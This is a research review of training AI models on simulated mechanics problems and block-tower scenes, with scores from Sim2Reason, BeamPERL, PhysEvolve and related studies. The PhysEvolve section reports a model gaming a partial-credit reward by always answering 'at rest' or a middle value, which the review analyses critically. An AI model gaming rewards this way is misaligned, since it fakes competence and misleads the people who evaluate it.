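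Half a second after release, both blocks are moving at 4.9 × 0.5 = 2.45 metres per second, one down and the other up.

MuJoCo gets the same figure. The program then describes the scene in English from templates and picks a body, a quantity and a moment to ask about. A numeric question would be: how fast is the 3 kg block moving 0.5 seconds after release? The reverse question would be: if the 1 kg block is rising at 2.45 metres per second after 0.5 seconds, what is the mass of the other block? Rearranging the formula gives

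$$m_1 = m_2\,\frac{gt + v}{gt - v} = 1 \times \frac{4.9 + 2.45}{4.9 - 2.45} = 3 \text{ kg}$$

The symbolic question asks for a formula for the speed after time $t$, which is $v = gt\,(m_1 - m_2)/(m_1 + m_2)$.

A simulation can run past the situation described in the question. If the lighter block starts 1 m below the pulley, it hits the pulley after 0.64 seconds, and what happens next depends on details not given in the question. The program therefore looks for sudden jumps in acceleration. It slides a window along the record and cuts the record off where a value lies at least five standard deviations from the window's average.

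Another filter removes questions that a model could answer with the wrong physics. Suppose a 2 kg block rests on a 3 kg block on a frictionless table, and someone pulls the lower block with 10 newtons. If friction holds the blocks together, both accelerate at 10 / 5 = 2 m/s². A model can get this right by treating them as a single 5 kg block, without working out whether the upper block slips. The program therefore simulates each scene again with one entity removed, or with parts glued together that could otherwise move against each other. If any of these changes leaves the answer the same, the program discards the question. About 15 percent of questions fail this check. The pulley question passes, because without the 1 kg block the other would fall freely and reach 4.9 metres per second, and with the blocks glued in place nothing would move.

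The reward has a 5 percent tolerance, so any answer to the numeric pulley question from 2.33 to 2.57 metres per second earns it. A model that rounds $g$ to 10 still earns the reward with its answer of 2.5, but dividing the 19.6 newtons by the heavier block's mass alone gives 3.27, which is outside the range.

Many of the generated questions are much harder than this. A sample question in an earlier draft by Prabhudesai and colleagues describes a level table with a moving block, a wall and two blocks joined by a spring, among other things. The task is to find the speed of the second of the joined blocks after 5.44 seconds, and the simulator's answer is 0.8802 metres per second. To solve it, a model has to work out the collisions in order and then the oscillation of the spring.

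During training, the language model only reads questions and writes solutions, and is never shown the simulated objects moving. The university's announcement, *CMU Researchers Train AI To Learn From Simulations* (Lindahl, 2026), makes the training sound different. It quotes Deepak Pathak, one of the researchers, describing the method as "letting models learn directly from the laws of nature through simulation."

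### What improved

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained five open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family. They trained four of them on about 6,400 numeric questions each, and the fifth, Qwen3-30B, on about half as many because its long answers mean that training takes a lot of compute. The table gives the models' scores before and after training. The olympiad test has 77 mechanics questions from the 1967 to 2025 papers of the International Physics Olympiad (IPhO), a contest for school students. The textbook test has 512 mechanics problems from H. C. Verma's *Concepts of Physics*, and the simulated test has new questions like those used in training.

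| Model | Olympiad mechanics | Textbook mechanics | Simulated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.68 → 13.15% | 31.9 → 39.5% | 4.8 → 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7 → 15.1% | 44.5 → 46.3% | 7.7 → 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.07 → 20.45% | 49.3 → 51.7% | 7.0 → 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.8 → 25.2% | 50.6 → 53.9% | 8.9 → 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 35.6 → 40.0% | 53.9 → 59.0% | 14.8 → 17.4% |

The olympiad gains range from 4.3 to 7.5 points. The abstract of *Sim2Reason* gives a range of 5 to 10 points, as does its plain-language summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, but three of the five models gained less than 5. The test has 77 questions, so the 32B model's gain of 5.4 points is about four more correct answers.

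Within the Qwen2.5 family, training on simulated problems raised scores roughly as much as doubling the model's size. The trained 3B model beat the untrained 7B model, and the trained 14B model narrowly beat the untrained 32B model. A newer generation of general training helped more, as Qwen3-30B scored 10 points higher than the trained Qwen2.5-32B without any training on the simulated problems.

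The largest gain came on JEEBench, a set of problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. On its text-only mechanics questions, the 32B model rose from 34.4 to 52.3 percent. On two other collections of physics problems, OlympiadBench and PHYSICS, it gained 3.1 and 3.7 points. Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the JEEBench gain to how closely the exam's mechanics problems match their simulated scenes. That can't be the whole explanation, because Verma's textbook covers similar topics and the same model gained only 3.3 points on it. The model may also have become better at giving its answers in the format the exam's scoring program requires.

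The training method mattered as much as the data. Prabhudesai and colleagues also collected 200,000 solutions to simulated questions from GPT-4, o3 and o4-mini and used them for supervised fine-tuning of the 32B model. Its score on simulated questions rose by 2 points, but its olympiad score fell from 19.8 to 15.9 percent. They suspect that copying other models' solutions moved the model too far from its earlier behaviour and damaged its general skills. Reinforcement learning changes the model's behaviour less because it strengthens solutions the model already writes some of the time.

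This result fits the view that models already learn mechanics from ordinary text and that simulator training mostly helps them use it. If the simulated problems contained physics that the model lacked, 200,000 worked solutions should have taught it more of that physics than pass-or-fail grades on 6,400 questions.

Training the 3B model on numeric questions raised its olympiad score from 5.68 to 13.15 percent, but training on symbolic questions raised it only to 7.46 percent, and training on reverse questions only to 5.84 percent. All three types use the same laws, so practice with the laws was not enough by itself. The model may have been too small to solve reverse questions often enough to learn from them.

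When the researchers left the shortcut questions in, the 3B model reached 7.14 percent, so removing about 15 percent of the questions accounted for 6 of the 7.5 points gained. That difference amounts to fewer than five olympiad questions on one small model. If the result holds for larger models, a small share of questions that reward the wrong physics can undo most of the benefit of training, and anyone who generates problems from a simulator needs a filter like this one.

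Some of the numbers also changed between versions of the paper. In the earlier draft, the 7B model gained only 1.3 points on the olympiad questions and lost 2.4 on the textbook problems. A 72B model that appears in the draft but not in the April version gained 5.3 points on the olympiad questions but lost 3.9 on the textbook problems. The correlation between models' scores on simulated and olympiad questions fell from 0.975 in the draft to 0.79 in the April version, which is still high enough to make simulated questions a useful rough test. The olympiad gains appear in both versions, but the draft gives less support to the claim that the training helps with ordinary textbook problems.

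### How much of the gain is mechanics

Practising any kind of long calculation probably improves performance on physics exams. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this by training the 3B model on DAPO-17K, a set of 17,000 mathematics problems, with the same kind of reinforcement learning. Its olympiad mechanics score rose from 5.68 to 9.98 percent. Mathematics alone therefore gave 4.3 of the 7.5 points gained with simulated problems, which leaves about 3 specific to the simulated problems. Training on a mixture of both gave 10.35 percent, less than training on the simulated problems alone.

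For the 32B model, training on simulated mechanics showed no advantage over training on mathematics. Prabhudesai and colleagues report that the simulator-trained Qwen2.5-32B scored 25.2 percent on the olympiad questions. DAPO-32B and LIMO-32B, which other teams trained from the same starting model on mathematics problems, scored 24.7 and 25.5 percent. Prabhudesai and colleagues compare these two scores with the 40.0 percent of their trained Qwen3-30B, but that model already scored 35.6 percent before the training. The teams used different methods and amounts of data, so the comparison between the Qwen2.5-32B models is looser than the one with the 3B model.

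Simulator training compares more favourably with training on human-written physics problems. Prime P1 30B, which another team trained on more than 5,000 physics problems from olympiads and textbooks, scored 38.6 percent, against 40.0 for the simulator-trained Qwen3-30B, a difference of about one question. The simulated problems worked about as well as a curated collection without anyone having to write or check them, which is useful even if both kinds of training mostly improve general problem solving.

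Other results also point to a general improvement. The simulator-trained 32B model gained 4.4 points on MATH 500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 1.7 on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Larger gains on simulated questions also didn't always come with larger gains on olympiad problems. Qwen2.5-14B improved by 10.0 points on simulated numeric questions and Qwen3-30B by only 2.6, yet both improved by 4.4 points on olympiad problems.

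Qwen3-30B's average answer also grew longer during training, within a range of roughly 6,500 to 8,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and accuracy on simulated questions rose with it. In the billiards experiment by Wang and colleagues, deeper reasoning alone raised a model's score by tens of points, so longer answers could account for part of the olympiad gain. No table in the Sim2Reason paper compares the trained model with an untrained one that reasons at the same length.

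The published solutions from before and after training show several kinds of improvement. In an olympiad problem about Comet Encke, the untrained model used the right law but made an arithmetic error of a factor of ten and got an orbital period of 61 days. The trained model got about 3.3 years. In a problem about gravitational waves, the untrained model lost a factor of two while differentiating.

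On one satellite problem, the trained model used better mechanics than the untrained one. A satellite is circling the Earth at speed $v_0$ when its engine misfires and pushes it straight towards the Earth, giving it a speed of $\beta v_0$ in that direction. The task is to find how large $\beta$ must be for the satellite to escape. The untrained model subtracted the push from the orbital speed, as if the two lay along the same line. They are at right angles, so the new speed is $v_0\sqrt{1 + \beta^2}$. Escape requires a speed of $\sqrt{2}\,v_0$, which gives $\beta = 1$, and the trained model found this answer. Such examples show that some of the new right answers come from better physics, but the researchers picked the examples and do not count how many answers fall into each group.

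Another reason for doubt is that all the trained models come from the Qwen family. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes experiments in which a mathematics version of Qwen2.5 gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. Random rewards helped Llama and OLMo2 models little or made them worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the effect to test problems that the Qwen model had memorised. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of the same contamination in Qwen3-8B. Other researchers dispute that memorisation is the main cause.

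The simulator-trained model's gain on MATH 500 is therefore weak evidence of better mathematics. Olympiad problems have also been public for decades, so training could have made the models better at recalling them, but the experiments on the 3B model count against this explanation. If any reward were enough to bring out memorised solutions, reverse questions and unfiltered questions should have helped about as much as the filtered numeric ones, but they hardly helped. Training with random rewards, or training a model from another family, would test this better.

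The tests also don't measure whether models can read diagrams. For the olympiad and textbook problems, GPT-4o wrote captions to replace the figures, and the researchers used only text problems from the other physics collections. Replacing a picture with a good caption seems to lower a model's score only slightly. In *ScienceArena*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave twelve vision-language models a dozen science questions that depend on a picture. The models scored 72.8 percent with the picture, 71.7 with a carefully checked description and 49.9 with neither. However, whoever writes a caption does part of the interpretation for the model, because they have to state which pulley is fixed and where the string goes.

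### Problems the simulator could not express

The best evidence that the models learned something general comes from problems outside the simulator's range. One problem from the Indian entrance exam involves a rocket that leaves the Earth and must escape the pull of both the Earth and the sun. The simulator's library contained a rocket leaving a planet and a miniature solar system, but had no way to combine them. The untrained 32B model failed all eight attempts, and the trained one succeeded in four.

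The problem gives the Earth's escape speed as 11.2 kilometres per second, the sun's mass as 300,000 Earth masses and its distance as 25,000 Earth radii. Escape speed squared is proportional to mass divided by distance, so for the sun alone it is 300,000 / 25,000 = 12 times the Earth's value. The energies needed to escape the two bodies add up, and so do the squared speeds:

$$v = 11.2 \times \sqrt{1 + 12} \approx 40.4 \text{ km/s}$$

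The closest option is 42. The untrained model miscalculated the sun's part and then added the two speeds instead of their squares. In its published solution, the trained model correctly added the squares. But for the sun's part it used a figure of about 42 kilometres per second, "based on standard solar data", instead of working it out from the ratios, and it then ignored the Earth's part as too small to matter. So the example meant to show learning beyond the simulator contains both a real improvement in physics and a remembered number.

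Broader evidence comes from the PHYSICS collection, which sorts problems by level. The 32B model gained 2.8 points on problems at high-school level or below, 1.1 on high-school olympiad problems, 0.5 on undergraduate problems and 5.6 on postgraduate problems. Simulated blocks and pulleys are most like the easier problems, yet the model improved most at the hardest level. Prabhudesai and colleagues interpret this as a sign of stronger reasoning over many steps. That is plausible, but we would also expect this pattern if the training mainly taught the model to keep a long calculation in order.

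### A model that learned a recipe for beams

No one seems to have independently replicated Sim2Reason. *PhysEvolve* uses a similar idea for a vision-language model. The closest test with written problems is *BeamPERL* (Hage and Buehler, 2026), which trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters to calculate the forces on the supports of a loaded beam. A program solved each problem exactly, and the model received a reward for the correct answer.

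The training set had 189 beams, from three lengths, three loads and 21 load positions. Each beam had a single load and a support at each end. The torques about the left support must balance, so if a load $P$ sits at a distance $x$ from the left end of a beam of length $L$, the right support carries

$$R = \frac{P x}{L}$$

If a 4 m beam is supported at both ends and a 100-newton load sits 1 m from the left end, the right support carries 25 newtons. If the right support moves to 2 m from the left end, balancing torques gives 100 × 1 / 2 = 50 newtons. A model that has learned to balance torques gets both cases right, but one that has learned only to multiply the load by $x/L$, the load's distance from the left end divided by the beam's length, answers 25 newtons both times. That model can still solve problems with several loads by applying the formula to each load and adding the results, as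 long as the supports stay at the ends.

After training, Hage and Buehler's model answered correctly on the first attempt 66.7 percent more often than the untrained model. It also handled beams with more loads than any in training, but it failed when the supports were moved, even though the same equations apply. Versions from the middle of training reasoned best. Further training kept the reward high but made the model less reliable on unfamiliar problems. Hage and Buehler conclude that exact rewards taught the model solution templates instead of the equilibrium equations.

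It is unsurprising that a model this small, trained on so few beams, learned a recipe, since nothing in the data distinguished $x/L$ from the general rule. Prabhudesai and colleagues use far more varied scenes, and their shortcut filter removes some of the questions that a recipe could answer. But a filter that removes or glues parts would not have caught the beam recipe, which uses every part of the problem and fails only in arrangements missing from the training set. The beam study tested for such a recipe by changing one feature of a problem while keeping the law the same. Prabhudesai and colleagues report no such test for their pulleys and slopes.

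### How the leading models score

The gains from simulator training matter less for the leading models, which already do very well on written olympiad physics. Zhao and colleagues tested fourteen models on the theory exam of the 2026 International Physics Olympiad, and six scored 29.75 out of 30: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max. All the models came out before the exam in July 2026, so they are unlikely to have memorised the answers, though Zhao and colleagues caution that companies may update a model without changing its name. Gemini 3.5 Flash graded the answers using the official marking scheme. On exams from 2025, its total scores were within one point of those given by olympiad medallists.

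Huawei's assistant Celia scored 28.6 on the same exam under the official marking rules, according to 千龙网's *华为小艺在国际物理奥赛 IPhO 2026高分超出理论金牌线，展现硬核物理推理实力* (2026), which reads like a company announcement. The exam included a problem on balancing torques in a fluid.

In Zhao and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.45 on the 2025 exam, above the best human contestant's 29.2 and the gold medal cutoff of 23.4. Huang (2026), in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*, had the same model write several solutions to each part and combine them, and it earned full marks in all five runs. Huang acknowledges that the model came out after the exam and may have trained on it. But recall of the published solutions would not explain how it also found errors in the official problems and solutions. Huang confirmed these errors and could not find them mentioned publicly.

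Large models trained on real physics problems have also scored close to the best models and human contestants. *P1-VL* (2026) reports that its open-weight model, working within a system that checks and revises answers, averaged 40.9 points over thirteen physics contests, compared with 42.7 for Gemini 3 Pro, 42.2 for the best human contestants and 40.6 for GPT-5.2. Nobody seems to have published a training run of similar size with simulated problems.

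Models did less well on the 2025 European Physics Olympiad. The best of the fourteen models Zhao and colleagues tested scored 23.6 out of 30, and two scored 8.2. The models received that exam as text only, which may have lowered their scores.

It is unclear whether simulated problems could still teach the leading models anything. The simulated questions can at least be harder than olympiad ones. Before training, Qwen3-30B correctly answered 35.6 percent of the olympiad mechanics questions but only 14.8 percent of the simulated ones. Much of that difficulty probably comes from tracking a long series of collisions, and a leading model could use a program for that.

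The mistakes that medallists found in the work of GPT-5, an older model, suggest a better use for simulated problems. In a 2025 olympiad problem about a coupled mechanical system, GPT-5 wrote detailed equations but missed that the total force stays constant, and it scored zero on two parts. Its algebra was consistent but described the wrong situation. Simulated problems target this kind of error when a model can't solve them with a wrong picture of how the parts interact, which the shortcut filter is meant to ensure. Prabhudesai and colleagues have tried them only on models that still fail most olympiad problems.

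## Whether training on simulated scenes carries over to new tasks and real images

To apply mechanics to a picture, a vision-language model must first turn the scene into the kind of words and numbers that a written physics problem supplies. Most experiments on whether simulated pictures teach models to do this use towers of toy blocks, because a tower is simple enough that we can state exactly what the model should have learned.

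### The mechanics of a block tower

Put a cube with 10 cm sides on top of another. Gravity pulls on the upper cube as if its whole weight were at its centre. If that centre is 4 cm to the right of the lower cube's centre, it is still 1 cm inside the edge, and the torque of the weight about the edge presses the cube onto its support. At 6 cm the centre is 1 cm past the edge, so the torque turns the cube the other way and it falls. If $x$ is the sideways offset and $s$ the length of a side, the cube stays up when

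$$|x| < \frac{s}{2}$$

A builder can use the same number to repair the tower, by moving the cube by $-x$. Extra cubes underneath make no difference if they are in line, because the top two cubes together have their centre at $x/2$ and the top three at $x/3$, so every lower joint is safer than the top one.

A tower with several blocks out of line is harder to judge. Suppose three cubes are stacked, each 4 cm further to the right than the one below. Each upper cube's centre lies over the cube beneath it, but the tower still falls because the combined centre of the upper two is 6 cm to the right of the bottom cube's centre, past that cube's edge. To judge such a tower, a person or a model has to find the average position of everything above each joint.

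### Practising one task and trying another

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues used the simpler kind of tower, with every block in line except one. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight vision-language model from Alibaba, on each of four tasks, using 10,000 simulated pictures per task. Each copy learned either by trial and error or from worked examples. In two tasks, the top block is off-centre, and the model either judges whether the tower is stable or gives the shift that would centre the block. In the other two, the remaining block lies on the floor beside the tower, and the model gives either the sideways shift that would bring it over the tower or both that shift and the height to lift it.

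The models did well on the tasks they practised. On new pictures from the same simulator, the model trained by trial and error judged stability correctly 94.3 percent of the time, and the one trained on worked examples did so 96.9 percent of the time. On each of the shifting tasks, the models averaged more than 17 out of 20 points. They did much worse on one another's tasks.

| Practised task | Tested task | Trial and error | Worked examples |
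|---|---|---|---|
| Centring the top block | Judging stability (best score 1) | 0.788 | 0.624 |
| Judging stability | Centring the top block (best score 20) | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| Centring the top block | Shifting a block from the floor (best score 20) | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Shifting and lifting a block from the floor | Shifting it only (best score 20) | 5.4 | 19.3 |

A model that can centre the top block must have some estimate of $x$, and to judge stability it only has to compare $x$ with half a block. After training by trial and error, the 8B model judged 78.8 percent of towers correctly. (The paper's text gives 62.4 percent for both training methods, but its tables give 78.8 for trial and error.) This is the best evidence in the study that acting helps a model learn, but the other models did not show the same result. With the 32-billion-parameter version, only training on worked examples carried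 over to stability judgments, and with the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B neither method did. The 8B model was also above chance before any training.

The scores of 10.6 and 12.2 for centring are hard to interpret because some towers are already stable, and a model earns points on those for hardly moving the block.

The failure with the block on the floor is more informative. The camera angle and block size never change, so the correct shift is always the same multiple of the distance in pixels. The tasks differ only in that the block on the floor is further away. A model that had learned the multiple could have used it there too, but the models scored about zero. The video generators that Kang and colleagues trained failed similarly when a ball's speed was outside the training range.

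Some low scores result from wrongly formatted answers. The model trained by trial and error to shift and lift a block kept giving two numbers when the task asked for one. When Schulze Buschoff and colleagues counted only its readable answers, its average score rose from 5.4 to 12.8.

A probe could recover both a tower's stability and the offset from the untrained model's activations, and training barely changed this. The models therefore had the offset available, but they used it reliably only in the task where training had rewarded its use.

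The models may still have learned something reusable. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues took copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on centring and gave them 100 further training steps on stability judgments. Copies that had learned centring from worked examples reached between 77.8 and 84.4 percent, more than a model with no centring training given the same 100 steps. Among copies that had learned by trial and error, the one with 2,000 steps of centring reached 74.9 percent and the one with 10,000 steps only 58.8, so longer training on centring made the model worse at learning to judge stability. Hage and Buehler saw something similar with beams, where versions from the middle of training reasoned best.

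Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tried training for up to 48,000 steps, letting the model reason at length, and leaving the part that processes images unchanged, but none of these improved transfer. They also trained a model first to shift blocks from the floor and then to judge towers with a displaced top block. The model had then been trained on both the instruction to shift a block and pictures of displaced top blocks, but it still could not centre a top block.

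In another version, the model saw three pictures in a row, with a move between each, and chose the last move. It learned this well but could not then do the same task from a single picture. But it had not chosen the first two moves, so it still never saw the result of a move it had chosen.

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues point out that they stored the models' weights at reduced precision and trained only small sets of added weights, called adapters. They also tested no model above 32 billion parameters and relied mostly on single-action tasks. *ICPRL* (2026) instead describes a vision-language model trained on a large collection of multi-turn attempts at physical tasks, and reports state-of-the-art results on interactive tasks the model had not practised. Practice over several turns may therefore help where training on a single guess per picture did not.

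### Photographs of real towers

An early experiment on transfer from simulated to real block towers used networks that process images but not language. Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*, simulated 180,000 towers of two to four blocks and randomly varied the camera position, background and lighting. For the real test, they stacked painted wooden cubes by hand in front of a white bedsheet, steadied each tower with a pole, then pulled the pole away and filmed the result. They did this 493 times.

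The network that did best on real towers judged 69.0 percent of them correctly, against 86.5 percent of simulated ones. Its earlier training on ordinary photographs improved only its score on real towers. Without that training, it still scored 86.5 percent on simulated towers but 59.2 percent on real ones. Another network did about as well on real towers as the ten people tested.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) called this work an exciting step but said the networks generalised only to a limited extent, for example from towers of two and three cubes to towers of four. Lerer and colleagues found that their networks overestimated the stability of real blocks. They had not tried to match the simulated blocks' physical properties to those of the real ones, and suspected that the two differed.

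Later studies use 100 of these photographs to test vision-language models. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2023) reports that people judged only 65.6 percent of the towers correctly, while GPT-4V, the best model of the time, did slightly better than guessing.

In the 2026 study, models trained by trial and error to judge stability got 60 percent of the photographs right, and those trained on worked examples got 59 percent. With 100 photographs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so 60 percent is hard to distinguish from either guessing or human performance. The fall from above 94 percent is far too large to be due to chance. The photographs look different from the training pictures, and the mechanics may differ too. In the training pictures only the top block is out of line, whereas in a hand-stacked tower any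 block may be, so a model that checks only the top block will sometimes be wrong.

An earlier experiment by the same group avoids this mismatch. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, trained two smaller Qwen models on simulated towers in which every block could be out of line. After training on towers of two to four blocks, the models judged new towers of those heights with 68 to 83 percent accuracy, compared with 62 to 71 percent for people. On towers of five to seven blocks, they were less accurate but still better than the untrained models. On the photographs, the larger model did better than guessing only for towers of four blocks.

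The researchers also trained a model on people's answers instead of the correct answers from the simulator. People agreed with the simulator only 63.5 percent of the time, yet this model did better on the photographs than the one trained on the simulator's answers. One possible reason is that a model trained on the simulator's answers learns any cue in a rendered picture that helps predict them, including cues that photographs lack. People's answers depend on what people notice, and they notice much the same things in photographs.

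A second task in the 2025 study used pyramids of blocks with one red block. The model had to say whether any other block would fall if the red one were not there. In the smallest pyramid, with two blocks below and one on top, this amounts to judging a tower of two blocks. Even so, training only on pyramids or only on towers did not improve judgments of the other, though models trained on both did well at both.

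Balazadeh, Ataei and colleagues (2024) claim in *Physics Context Builders* that what a model learns from simulated towers transfers successfully to real ones. They made about 4,900 simulated pictures of stacked objects and trained PaliGemma-3B, a small Google model, on questions about them. The model judged 87.6 percent of the simulated stacks correctly. On photographs of real stacks of 3D-printed objects, it scored 65 percent when asked about the whole stack and 70 percent when asked about a single object.

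However, there are only 20 of these photographs, and 13 show stable stacks, so answering "stable" every time would also score 65 percent on whole stacks. The untrained model scored 65 percent on whole stacks and 75 percent on single objects, so training did not improve accuracy. The paper also reports an F1 score, which penalises one-sided answers, and for whole stacks it rose from 51.2 to 64.4 with training. If the score weights the two answers by how often each is the correct one, a model that called every stack stable would score exactly 51.2. The trained model was apparently distinguishing some unstable stacks from stable ones, even though it got no more stacks right overall.

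Balazadeh and colleagues also had their small model describe scenes in words for a larger model. With the descriptions, GPT-4o's accuracy on whole stacks rose from 59.6 to 85.1 percent in simulation and from 55 to 70 percent on the photographs, a gain of three stacks. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved by a similar amount in simulation but dropped slightly on the photographs, from 60.0 to 57.9 percent. The descriptions clearly help with simulated stacks, but 20 photographs are too few to show how well they work for real ones.

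### Taller, flatter and moving stacks

Transfer can also fail gradually, as the test moves further from the training pictures. Han, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *From Diagnosis to Improvement*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ShapeStacks, a collection of MuJoCo simulations of two to six stacked objects. The model first learned from 3,000 solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with the reasoning written out. It then practised on the other 10,618 training examples by reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose from 52.2 to 77.1 percent, above the 64.1 percent of o3 and close to the 77.9 percent of human experts. (The paper describes this as a gain of 47.7 percent, which is relative to the starting score. In points the gain is about 25.)

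One of three tests of how far the skill carried over varied the height of the stacks. A model trained only on stacks of two or three objects improved from 58.0 to 68.3 percent on stacks of four to six. A model trained on the tall stacks improved less on the short ones, from 53.1 to 57.3 percent. Han and colleagues suggest that tall stacks are so hard to judge that a model learns little from its attempts at them.

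Another test used two-dimensional towers drawn in a different simulator. The model trained on ShapeStacks improved from 51.0 to 65.8 percent on these. Training directly on two-dimensional towers raised the score to 91.8 percent, so training in three dimensions gave about a third of that improvement.

In the hardest test, an outside force acts on a stack of blocks and the model has to predict whether the stack will hold. The score barely rose, from 50.4 to 50.9 percent. Understanding balance helps with this task, but the model also has to judge how strong the push is and how it affects each block. Because the test requires more mechanics and also uses unfamiliar images, it is hard to tell from a failure which of the two was the obstacle.

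Training on the written solutions seems to have helped with transfer. With reinforcement learning alone, the model scored 74.5 percent on ShapeStacks but only 52.0 percent on the flat towers. With the solutions alone, it scored 52.4 and 59.0 percent, and with both, 77.1 and 65.8 percent. Without the solutions, the model kept making the mistake of concluding that a stack must be stable because nothing in the picture was moving.

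This may also explain why worked examples helped so little in the block-tower study, where each example gave a number but no reasoning. But Prabhudesai and colleagues found that copying solutions lowered a text model's olympiad score.

Recognizing objects more accurately is not enough for a model to judge whether a tower is stable. Han and colleagues tested two relatives of their starting model, one that other researchers had trained on spatial questions and one trained on mathematical and scientific reasoning. Neither did better on ShapeStacks than the starting model. Balazadeh and colleagues trained a model only to count and name stacked objects. It learned to do both perfectly, but its stability judgments didn't improve.

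Before training, many of the models used height as a rule of thumb for stability. Han and colleagues built taller stacks by piling up copies of a pair of stacked cubes, which leaves the offset that decides stability unchanged. InternVL3-14B, an open-weight model, strongly favoured "stable" for two cubes and leaned towards "unstable" for six. The rule is a reasonable guess because tall stacks are often riskier in ordinary life, but height doesn't affect whether these particular stacks balance.

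### Questions about removing an object

The paired simulations in *PhysEvolve* show balls that fly between floating walls and drop into pits. In one example, an orange ball lands in the left pit in the first run. For the second run, the simulator removes one wall and the other balls, and the orange ball lands in the middle pit. The model answers questions about the second run after watching only the first.

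Qwen3-VL-8B was again the model tested, and it attempted each of 2,167 questions four times. The table below gives its scores before training, after training on paired runs, and after simpler training on a single run per scene. PhysBench covers many kinds of physical question, CausalPhys uses videos of real scenes, and ContPhy uses simulations of cloth, fluids, ropes and soft objects, none of which appeared in the training scenes.

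| Test | Questions | Before | Single runs | Paired runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysBench, all | 9,802 | 52.9% | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| PhysBench, throwing | 410 | 46.1% | 45.9% | 54.9% |
| CausalPhys, all | 3,057 | 53.9% | 55.8% | 54.5% |
| ContPhy, all | 1,950 | 37.1% | 37.4% | 39.5% |
| ContPhy, effect of a removal | 122 | 44.3% | 43.4% | 51.6% |
| ContPhy, reaching a pit (Goal-Pit) | 90 | 20.0% | 25.6% | 44.4% |

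The large gains are on small sets of questions. The model went from 18 right answers to 40 on Goal-Pit, and from 54 to 63 on questions about the effect of removing something. These two sets account for 31 of its 48 additional right answers on ContPhy. The improvement on throwing is better supported, since the model got 69 questions right that it had previously got wrong, and only 33 wrong that it had previously got right.

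Overall, training had almost no net effect on accuracy. On PhysBench, the trained model correctly answered 754 questions it had missed before training, but missed 700 it had previously answered correctly. The net gain of 54 could be chance. On CausalPhys, the net gain was 17. Gains on some types of question were also partly offset by losses on others. The model got about 75 more right answers on throwing, collision and motion questions combined, but only 27 more in the dynamics category that contains them. Unless some questions count under two types, it must have got nearly 50 fewer right on the other 440 or so dynamics questions.

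The Goal-Pit questions also closely resemble the training questions. A training question asks what we can do to make a given ball drop into a given pit, and offers the removal of one wall or another "and other balls". The printed Goal-Pit example uses the same wording, including the phrase about other balls. Answering a familiar question about soft objects is still transfer, because they bounce and settle differently from the rigid objects used in training, but it is much narrower than the general ability to reason about removals that the paper claims.

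A control experiment gives some evidence that the paired runs matter. When the model was trained without them, it scored 21.1 percent on Goal-Pit, about the same as before training. But the questions about removals depend on the paired runs, so the model trained without those questions too. Its lack of improvement could therefore come from missing practice with the physics, with the wording of the questions, or with both.

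The way the system selects questions may also leave a shortcut. It includes a question about removing an object only if the removal changes where the ball lands. This avoids trivial questions, but it also means the pit where the ball lands in the video is never the right answer, so a model could rule out that option without working out any motion. Adding some removals that don't change where the ball lands would remove this shortcut.

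On CausalPhys, the only one of the three tests made up entirely of real-world videos, the simpler training scored higher than the paired runs, 55.8 percent to 54.5. This is odd because the simpler training had gone badly wrong.

In that version, the model estimated quantities such as a ball's later position or starting speed and received partial credit for close answers, which was meant to help it learn before it could give exact ones. When it predicted what would happen next, its average reward was 0.373 out of 1, but it never gave an exact answer in 100 rounds of training. When it estimated a physical property such as friction, its average reward was 0.787, but only 5.4 percent of its answers were exact. It had learned to answer that objects started at rest, or to pick the middle value on the list.

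A model can get most of the credit for estimating friction by always giving a middle value, without watching the video. Suppose the true friction coefficient is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and each answer is scored by dividing its error by 0.8 and subtracting the result from 1. A model that always answers 0.5 is off by 0.24 on average, so it scores 0.7 on average while being right one time in five.

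If a model that learned such tricks gains almost 2 points on CausalPhys, a gain of that size is poor evidence that a model has learned mechanics. The gain might come from familiarity with the question format, or from chance, since the researchers trained each version only once.

### Why the results differ

Variety in the training scenes probably explains some of the differences. If the camera is fixed, a model can learn in pixels how far the top cube can be offset before it falls. When a 10 cm cube is 40 pixels wide, that limit is 20 pixels. From half the distance, the same cube is about 80 pixels wide and the limit is 40. A model that still used 20 would predict that a cube offset by 30 pixels must fall, although it is less than 4 cm off-centre and stable. Lerer and colleagues moved the camera during training, so their networks could not rely on a fixed pixel limit.

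They also used 18 times as many simulated towers as Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, so it is hard to credit variety alone. The 2025 study provides a cleaner comparison because its training sets were the same size. Models trained on 5,000 towers and 5,000 pyramids were more reliable on the photographs than models trained on 10,000 structures of one kind. Kang and colleagues' video generators also improved on new scenes when their training covered more combinations of objects.

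Training on questions about interventions helps less broadly than *PhysEvolve* suggests. The pyramid task is also a question about removing an object, but practice on it did not improve results on plain towers. To answer such questions, a model must consider events that the picture doesn't show, so describing the picture is not enough. A model can apparently still learn to answer one type of these questions without learning how forces balance, which all of them require.

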